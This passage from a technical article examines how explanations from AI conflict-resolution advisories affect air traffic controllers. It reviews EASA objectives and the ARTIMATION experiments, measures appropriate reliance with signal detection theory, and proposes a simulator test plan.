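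The Bluebird paper places its agents between Levels 2 and 3, but it relies partly on EASA's advice that existing interface standards are enough for Level 1A. Relying on this advice is reasonable for familiar items such as sector boundaries and aircraft labels. If controllers later worked alongside these agents, the Bluebird team would also have to address EASA's objectives for human-AI teams. Watching an agent in a simulator doesn't test those objectives.

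### Explanations measured in seconds

EASA leaves the developer to decide how much detail an explanation should give and when. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan et al., 2025) offers a practical way to do this. The researchers started from a six-layer model for military information systems, in which the top layer takes about 10 seconds to absorb and the bottom one more than an hour. They worked with controllers to reduce this to four layers for an assistant that suggests runway sequences in the control tower at Alicante.

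| Layer | At Alicante | Reading time | Equivalent for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Under 5 seconds | "A and B: 2.2 NM in 6 minutes" |
| 2 | The new sequence and a short reason | Under 10 seconds | "B left 15. Left 10: 3.6 NM from C" |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to the change | Under 1 minute | Distances from A and C for each possible turn |
| 4 | A log of all changes, after the session | 1 to 5 minutes | The stored record and a replay |

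Assigning a time to each layer lets a developer calculate how much separation is lost while the controller uses it. Ten seconds on layer 2 would bring B about 0.3 NM closer to C after the 15-degree turn. A full minute on layer 3 would reduce the separation by 2.0 NM, to 6.2 NM. That is still legal, but the controller would have only about 35 seconds left to start the turn.

At Alicante, layer 2 gives each aircraft's expected time on the runway and, after a change of sequence, the new order. It wouldn't include the reason for the change, such as an arriving aircraft slowing down unexpectedly. The message meets the time limit, but it may not meet EXP-12's requirement to help the controller judge whether the new sequence is appropriate. If there is time, the controller can click through to layer 3 for the steps behind the change. Controllers had tried only simple prototypes when Venditti and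 colleagues published the design, so it is a sensible starting point but not evidence that the time limits suit live work.

### Do the rules force explanations on controllers?

Controllers often don't want an explanation during live work, particularly when they agree with the advisory. EASA's objectives, as written, allow for this. Under EXP-10, developers should assess the need for an explanation separately for each output, and under EXP-15 they should consider urgency and the user's needs when deciding its timing. The concept paper accepts explanations given on request or after the event, as well as knowledge acquired in training. It states that in a time-critical situation, users will neither need a real-time explanation nor benefit from one.

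That last statement goes too far for conflict resolution. The controller who cut B's turn to 10 degrees had time to read one line about C. In another note in the same section of its paper, EASA advises that the more an explanation concerns short-term tactics, the more the system should provide it before the decision or action. A turn to avoid C is a very short-term decision, so this note seems the better guide here. EXP-19 also requires warnings about unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to act.

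The guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION contain a similar tension. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure, but also for cases where the human's approach differs from the system's. These recommendations conflict for B's turn, which involves both time pressure and disagreement. One short line about C could satisfy both. Cocchioni and colleagues presented the guidelines to EASA experts, who found the added detail on front-line staff's needs useful.

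EASA's advice about trust may fit controllers less well. The concept paper suggests that users with little trust in a system might ask for more detail. But the controllers in the eleven-goal interviews mostly declined explanations when they distrusted the system, so longer messages could give them more to read without increasing their trust. EASA also lists other influences on trust, including good experience with the system and predictable decisions, which seem closer to what controllers asked for.

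A tool could also satisfy a literal reading of the objectives and still hinder its users. Suppose a developer fills a panel beside every advisory with all six kinds of content that EASA suggests. At four words a second, a 60-word panel takes 15 seconds to read, and in that time B gets 0.5 NM closer to C. Another developer, citing EASA's statement about time-critical situations, shows only "B left 15" and puts every reason behind a button. The controller who missed C was using this display.

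An authority would have grounds to object to both designs. Under EASA's note on EXP-11, an explanation should support the user's ability to do the task, and under EXP-12, the user should be able to judge the decision with it. But the objectives on explanations don't specify how many controllers must try the tool, in what traffic, or how well they must perform, so an authority that accepted a description of the screen as evidence could approve either design.

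EXP-10 gives developers a better option. They could classify advisories by whether a third aircraft determines the turn, then document why the tool automatically gives a reason only when one does. The authority would then have a specific reason for each explanation the tool shows or withholds, and controllers handling ordinary conflicts would have nothing extra to read.

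## Testing whether an explanation helps

To show that a display works, a developer needs results from people who have used it. ARTIMATION, the European project on transparent automation, ran such a test with 21 participants at the ENAC school in Toulouse. Hurter, Degas and colleagues report it in detail in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. They list 10 experts and 11 students in the abstract, but 11 experts and 10 students in the method section. The second split is probably right, since Cartocci and colleagues give the same numbers in their later analysis.

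### One solution, three displays

A genetic algorithm worked out the solutions. It starts with many candidates, each a full set of flight paths for the aircraft involved. It scores them on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It then keeps mostly the best candidates, combines and alters them, and repeats the process. The final solution comes from many rounds of small changes, so there is no chain of reasoning to display. The team instead displayed what the algorithm had tried.

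| Display | What it showed | For B's 15-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | The proposed paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft | B's new path, with the turn marked first and the return second, and "8.2 NM" beside C |
| Heat map | The same, plus green areas for path changes that keep more than 7 NM and red areas for those that don't | Red over the 10-degree left turn, green over the 15-degree one |
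| Storyboard | A series of pictures of the plan, sometimes a less efficient alternative, and a "limit" solution for a controller who delays | The turn, the passing of C and the return, then the latest moment at which 15 degrees still works |

ARTIMATION's black box gave more information than "B left 15". It included the predicted distance and the return to the route, two of the five items that TAPAS participants wanted to keep. The experiment therefore compared a fairly informative display with two fuller ones, and its results are weak evidence about the effect of showing no reason at all.

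The heat map also showed controllers how long they could wait, because the green area ended where a later turn would cause a conflict. Reading it took some learning. Where green and red overlapped, an aircraft could pass only if another aircraft changed its path.

### How a trial ran

The team took a 2016 traffic recording, set it in a fictional training sector and altered it to create conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by adding aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and three controllers checked the difficulty. Each trial had four steps:

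1. The participant watched a 45-second video of the traffic leading up to the conflict.
2. One of the displays appeared for 60 seconds. The participant could move on after 30.
3. The participant drew the solution they would now want to use.
4. The participant rated how well they understood the proposed solution and why the algorithm had produced it, then answered yes or no to whether they agreed with it.

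Everyone saw three conflicts with each display, the first as a warm-up, and filled in a longer questionnaire after each display. The researchers varied the order of the displays and which conflicts appeared with each, so that practice or tiredness would not favour one display. The whole session took less than two hours.

The third step could have been the most informative, because a drawing shows what the participant would do. But Hurter and colleagues report only ratings, brain signals and interviews, with no scores for the drawings. Even their "task performance" measure is the participants' own estimate of whether the tool would make them faster or more accurate.

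### What the ratings support

These are the average ratings after each display, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to operate the tool would be easy | 4.11 | 3.56 | 2.78 |
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
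| It would let me solve conflicts faster | 3.22 | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| I felt confident when using it | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| It improved my situation awareness | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The averages in the 2024 paper seem to leave out the students, although the study had 21 participants. One average is 4.11, which 21 whole-number ratings can't produce, since a total of 86 points gives 4.10 and 87 gives 4.14. Nine ratings can average 4.11, and Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) had already published matching figures for nine experts in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*. Only the average for wanting to use the heat map differs, at 2.33 in 2022 and 2.23 in 2024. Nine ratings can't average 2.23, so it is probably a typing error.

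According to the 2022 paper, more explanation increases situation awareness and trust. With nine participants, the rise in average confidence from 2.89 to 3.22 is three rating points in total, which one participant moving from 2 to 5 could produce. The heat map's lead on situation awareness is one point from one participant.

The significance tests cover all 21 participants. They combine the statements about wanting to use the tool and liking it into one measure of acceptability. The black box scored higher on this measure than both the heat map (p = .033) and the storyboard (p < .001). It also scored higher than the storyboard on ease of use (p = .049) and understanding (p = .030). The displays did not differ significantly on confidence, and the differences reported for situation awareness are between students and experts. The results therefore reasonably support the preference for the black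 box, but they hardly support the idea that the fuller displays made people more confident or aware.

The nine experts rated whether they understood why the algorithm had produced a solution. Their average ratings for the three displays were 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22 in easy conflicts, and 3.44 for all three in hard conflicts. The difficulty of the traffic therefore affected the ratings far more than the display did. The heat map and storyboard were meant to show the reasons for a solution, but the experts felt no better informed with them.

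In the debriefings, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. When asked which they would want in future, six students chose the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard. One expert said that "ATCOs have one second to understand the proposal by a tool". Participants complained that the heat map covered other information on the radar screen and used red, which normally means that immediate action is needed. They feared that the storyboard would hold a controller's attention on one conflict while others developed.

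Many of these faults are specific to these drawings. A line such as "left 10: 3.6 NM from C" covers very little of the screen and has no red areas, so the vote against the heat map isn't evidence against it. A harder problem is that controllers may most need a reason in complex traffic, where the display is hardest to read. Most participants saw little use for AI advice when only two aircraft were in conflict and more use for it with three or more, but they found the fuller displays less suitable in complex traffic.

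### Opposite findings on the heat map

Cartocci and colleagues later compared only the heat map and the black box, evidently with the same group of people. They combined responses to the same two statements, about wanting to use the tool and liking it, and reported that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = .048). In the 2024 paper, however, the black box scored higher on those statements.

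The nine experts' averages make the 2024 version more believable. They gave the black box 3.5 and the heat map 2.5 on the two statements together. The heat map could lead in the whole group only if the other 12 participants favoured it by more than 0.75 points on average. But the 2024 paper found no significant difference between the displays among students, and most students chose the black box in the debriefings.

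The later paper may have reversed the direction of the effect, or the two analyses may have used different data. The papers also describe the procedure differently, with three conflicts per display in one and two in the other. Until the team explains the discrepancy, a developer shouldn't cite this experiment as evidence that heat maps make controllers more willing to use AI.

The brain signals are inconclusive. Among the experts, the index meant to measure acceptance tended to be higher for the storyboard than for the black box (p = .088), although none of them chose the storyboard. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the index captures an instant reaction and the questionnaires capture a considered one. That is possible, but a difference this uncertain may also be noise.

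### What thirty seconds of looking leaves out

Participants had at least 30 seconds with each display. If a controller studied B's turn for that long before giving the instruction, B would get 1.0 NM closer to C, but in the experiment the delay had no consequences. Participants also had no pilots calling, no second conflict to find and no planner asking about the next flight, so the trials couldn't measure how much attention a display takes from other traffic.

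The 30-second minimum viewing time also hid differences in speed. Someone who understood the black box in three seconds and someone who needed 25 seconds for the heat map would both have moved on at 30. The experts said the black box was faster, and they were probably right, but nobody measured how long each one took to understand.

These conditions favoured the fuller displays, because participants had time to read them, yet the experts still preferred the black box. The same heat map or storyboard seems unlikely to do better when controllers have a busy sector to run. But the conditions may also have worked against explanations. The paper mentions no deliberately wrong solutions, and most participants thought the algorithm's proposals were good. An explanation of good advice takes time to read and can't reveal a mistake.

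Familiarity also helped the black-box display, which resembled the tools controllers already use, while participants had only a short training session with the other two. Some of the disagreement was about the algorithm rather than the display. The algorithm tended to change the paths of few aircraft, whereas experienced controllers said they might spread the changes across more aircraft so that no single flight took too much of the delay. A controller who dislikes a solution for that reason may also rate its display poorly.

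### The best chart of the wrong factors

ARTIMATION's other experiment concerned take-off delays, which matter for planning traffic. The team explained a model's delay predictions with SHAP, the method Hamm used for conflict resolution, and with LIME and DALEX. LIME fits a simple model to cases close to the one in question, and DALEX is a software package that offers several kinds of explanation. In the charts Fennedy and colleagues describe, red bars marked factors that increased the delay, green bars marked those that reduced it, and a blue bar showed the final prediction.

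Controllers found the DALEX version the most usable of the three and preferred it, but they also objected that the factors in all three had little operational relevance. Without that objection, the team could have reported a clear winner and recommended it. Comparing displays can identify the best of those tested even when none of them explains the right thing.

Before the main trial, the team could show controllers the explanation and ask what they would do differently because of it. This short check would catch explanations that controllers can't act on. Suppose a chart attributes four minutes of delay to the day of the week. A controller can do nothing with that, but if the chart attributes the delay to a late inbound aircraft, someone can find out when it will arrive.

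### Why acceptance is the wrong target

One measure of an advisory tool is how often people accept its advice. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, quotes a member of the TAPAS project on the "impressive user acceptance" in its trials. A tool is useless if everyone rejects its advice, but a high acceptance rate can include bad advice.

Suppose a controller receives 100 advisories in a simulator. Ninety are good, and the other ten would lead to a loss of separation.

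| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted, of 90 | 80 | 78 |
| Bad advisories accepted, of 10 | 6 | 2 |
| All advisories accepted | 86 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 80 + 4 = 84 | 78 + 8 = 86 |

The acceptance rate falls by six points, which would look like a failure. Yet the controller makes two more correct decisions and accepts a third as many bad advisories. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting good advisories and rejecting bad ones, so measuring it takes two rates: the share of good advisories accepted (H) and the share of bad ones accepted (F). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines them in two ways:

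d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures the ability to tell good advice from bad, and it doubles from 0.97 to 1.95. c measures the general reluctance to accept advice, and it rises from −0.74 to −0.13. An explanation that only made controllers warier would raise c and leave d′ unchanged. Here both rise, so the controller has become warier and also better at telling good advice from bad.

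The gain in correct decisions depends on how common bad advice is. If p is the share of bad advisories, the explanation changes the number of correct decisions per advisory by 0.40p − 0.022(1 − p). The explanation therefore increases correct decisions only when more than about 5.2% of advisories are bad. If one advisory in 100 is bad, the controller would make 1.8 fewer correct decisions per 100 advisories with the explanation than without it.

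Rejecting a good advisory is less serious than accepting a bad one, because the controller usually resolves the conflict another way, with some extra work. If one advisory in 100 is bad, the explanation prevents 0.4 bad acceptances per 100 advisories and causes 2.2 needless rejections. It is still worth having if accepting a bad advisory is more than 5.5 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which seems a safe assumption when the result is a loss of separation.

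Reading time could change whether explanations help overall. At four seconds each, explanations for 100 advisories take 400 seconds to read. In the original case, that is 100 seconds for each bad acceptance prevented. If one advisory in 100 is bad, it is 1,000 seconds. If the controller misses another conflict while reading, that error could cancel much of the benefit. Showing a reason only when a third aircraft determines the turn would reduce reading time. If this happens with one advisory in five, reading takes 80 seconds instead of 400, but controllers would have no explanation to help them catch bad advisories among the other 80.

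Counting correct responses has one more weakness. A controller who accepts a good advisory may have had the same plan anyway, in which case the acceptance tells the researchers nothing about reliance. It helps to know what the controller would have done alone:

| Controller's own plan | Advisory | What a good decision looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Either one |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the plan; accepting is over-reliance |
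| Unsafe | Safe | Take the advice; rejecting is under-reliance |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Find a third solution |

Only the second and third rows separate people who rely on the tool wisely from those who rely on it too much or too little. Researchers can find out a controller's own plan as MUFASA did, by having the controller resolve a disguised version of the same conflict some weeks earlier, but controllers don't always repeat their own solutions. Asking for the plan just before the advisory appears is more accurate, but it makes controllers commit to a plan they might not otherwise have formed.

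### Automation bias

People tend to check a tool less when it is usually right. *Automation bias* is the habit of letting a tool's output replace one's own checking. It leads controllers to follow a bad advisory (an error of commission) or to overlook a conflict because the tool didn't flag it (an error of omission).

ARTIMATION's participants warned that controllers who trusted the tool might carry out its suggestions without checking them, and that their vigilance and skill could decline over time as a result. The participants had used the displays for less than two hours, so their predictions show which problems to test for but not how often these problems occur.

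Pushparaj, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-modal approach to measuring the effect of XAI*, looked directly for complacency. Their software predicted which exit an aircraft on final approach would use to leave the runway, and listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. Twelve participants worked through 67 trials in unusual situations while the researchers collected questionnaire, behavioural and physiological data. Higher perceived transparency was associated with more trust, mental effort and complacency, even when the predictions were often wrong.

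The pattern is worrying because participants seem to have based their trust on how open the system appeared rather than on how accurate its predictions were. It is also slightly odd that effort and complacency rose together. Perhaps participants put effort into reading the three factors and mistook that for checking the prediction. Fennedy and colleagues note that the study found no evidence that the explanations became more understandable or answered controllers' questions, which would fit this interpretation.

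The study can't establish that the explanations caused the complacency, because it relied on perceived transparency, and someone already inclined to trust a tool may well call it transparent. The 67 trials also came from only 12 people, and predicting a runway exit differs from advising on how to separate aircraft. MUFASA and MAHALO can't answer the question either, because their advisories were safe. It is therefore still unknown whether explanations reduce over-reliance on conflict advice.

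The effect probably depends on the explanation's content, because an explanation can prevent over-reliance only if it makes a wrong advisory easier to recognise. Suppose the software wrongly places C 1,000 feet above B and advises "B left 10". The controller can check the message "C 1,000 ft above" against the label on the radar screen. The message "B left 10 for safe and efficient separation" may sound reassuring but contains nothing to check. A study that records only whether an explanation was given would count both messages as explanations.

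### A test plan for an advisory tool

The test needs at least three displays: the advisory alone, the advisory with the real reason, and the advisory with an empty reason, such as the one about safe and efficient separation. If the real and empty reasons have the same effect, controllers are responding to the presence of a reason, not its content.

It also needs several kinds of advisory, because different mistakes leave different clues:

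| What the controller sees | What is wrong | How the controller could notice |
|---|---|---|
| "B left 15" | Nothing | |
| "B left 10" | The software has the wrong level for C | The stated level differs from C's radar label |
| "B left 10" | The controller has just told C to descend to B's level, and the software doesn't know | The stated level and the label still agree, so the controller has to remember the instruction |
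| No advisory | The software has missed a conflict | Only by checking the traffic |

Researchers must test controllers with deliberately wrong advisories only in a simulator. Once the tool is in use in a control centre, researchers can log its real mistakes but must not add any.

To detect a fall from 60% to 20% in the share of wrong advisories that controllers accept, a test needs about 23 wrong advisories per display, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% would take about 173. These figures treat every decision as independent, but one person's decisions resemble each other, so the real numbers are higher. A drop in acceptance of good advisories will be hard to measure even in a large study. Confirming a fall from 80 in 90 to 78 in 90 would take some 3,400 good advisories per display, so the team should report the range of losses consistent with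 its data.

The main measures are the instruction the controller gives and the separation that follows, since a controller who rejects a bad advisory can still choose a bad turn. The team should also record the time from the advisory to the instruction. To measure how much the display distracts from other work, they can start a second conflict elsewhere in the sector just as the advisory appears, and record how often and how late the controller deals with it. Delayed replies to pilots are another sign of distraction. Ratings of confidence and ease of use are worth collecting because they may explain a result, but they can't replace it.

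Test participants should see every display in both quiet and heavy traffic. Irish controllers in MUFASA accepted more advisories when they were busy, and controllers may skip an explanation in heavy traffic that they would read carefully in a quiet sector. According to CORDIS, TAPAS varied both traffic and automation levels over a week of trials, which shows that such testing is feasible with operational equipment.

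Complacency takes time and good experience to develop, and a participant who meets one wrong advisory in ten will soon become suspicious. In a longer test with fewer errors, twenty controllers could each do eight sessions of two and a half hours over two months, with 20 advisories an hour. If one advisory in 100 were wrong, they would see 80 wrong ones among 8,000, or about 27 for each of the three displays. This would take 400 hours of controllers' time, which is hard to spare when centres are short of staff. A team without that much time could run a shorter test with more wrong advisories, then bring some controllers back after a few weeks of routine practice with the tool. The longer test is better for measuring the effect of familiarity, because people's early preference for a display they know may fade.

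The team should write down what counts as success before the first session. For example, it might adopt the explanation only if controllers accept at least a third fewer bad advisories and there is no sign of more missed conflicts in heavy traffic. ARTIMATION measured understanding, agreement, acceptability, ease of use, trust, situation awareness, expected performance and brain signals. With so many measures, almost any display will do well on some of them, and the choice of which to emphasise can decide the conclusion.

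The team needs to test reports separately, with different people and no time pressure. It can take simulated events whose cause it knows, such as B's conflict with C after the 10-degree turn, and give investigators the recordings with or without the software's stored reason. It then counts how many identify why the software advised 15 degrees and how many state a cause that the records contradict, and measures how long they take. A storyboard that an executive controller has no time to read could do well in this test, since an investigator wants the order of events and can spend ten minutes reading.
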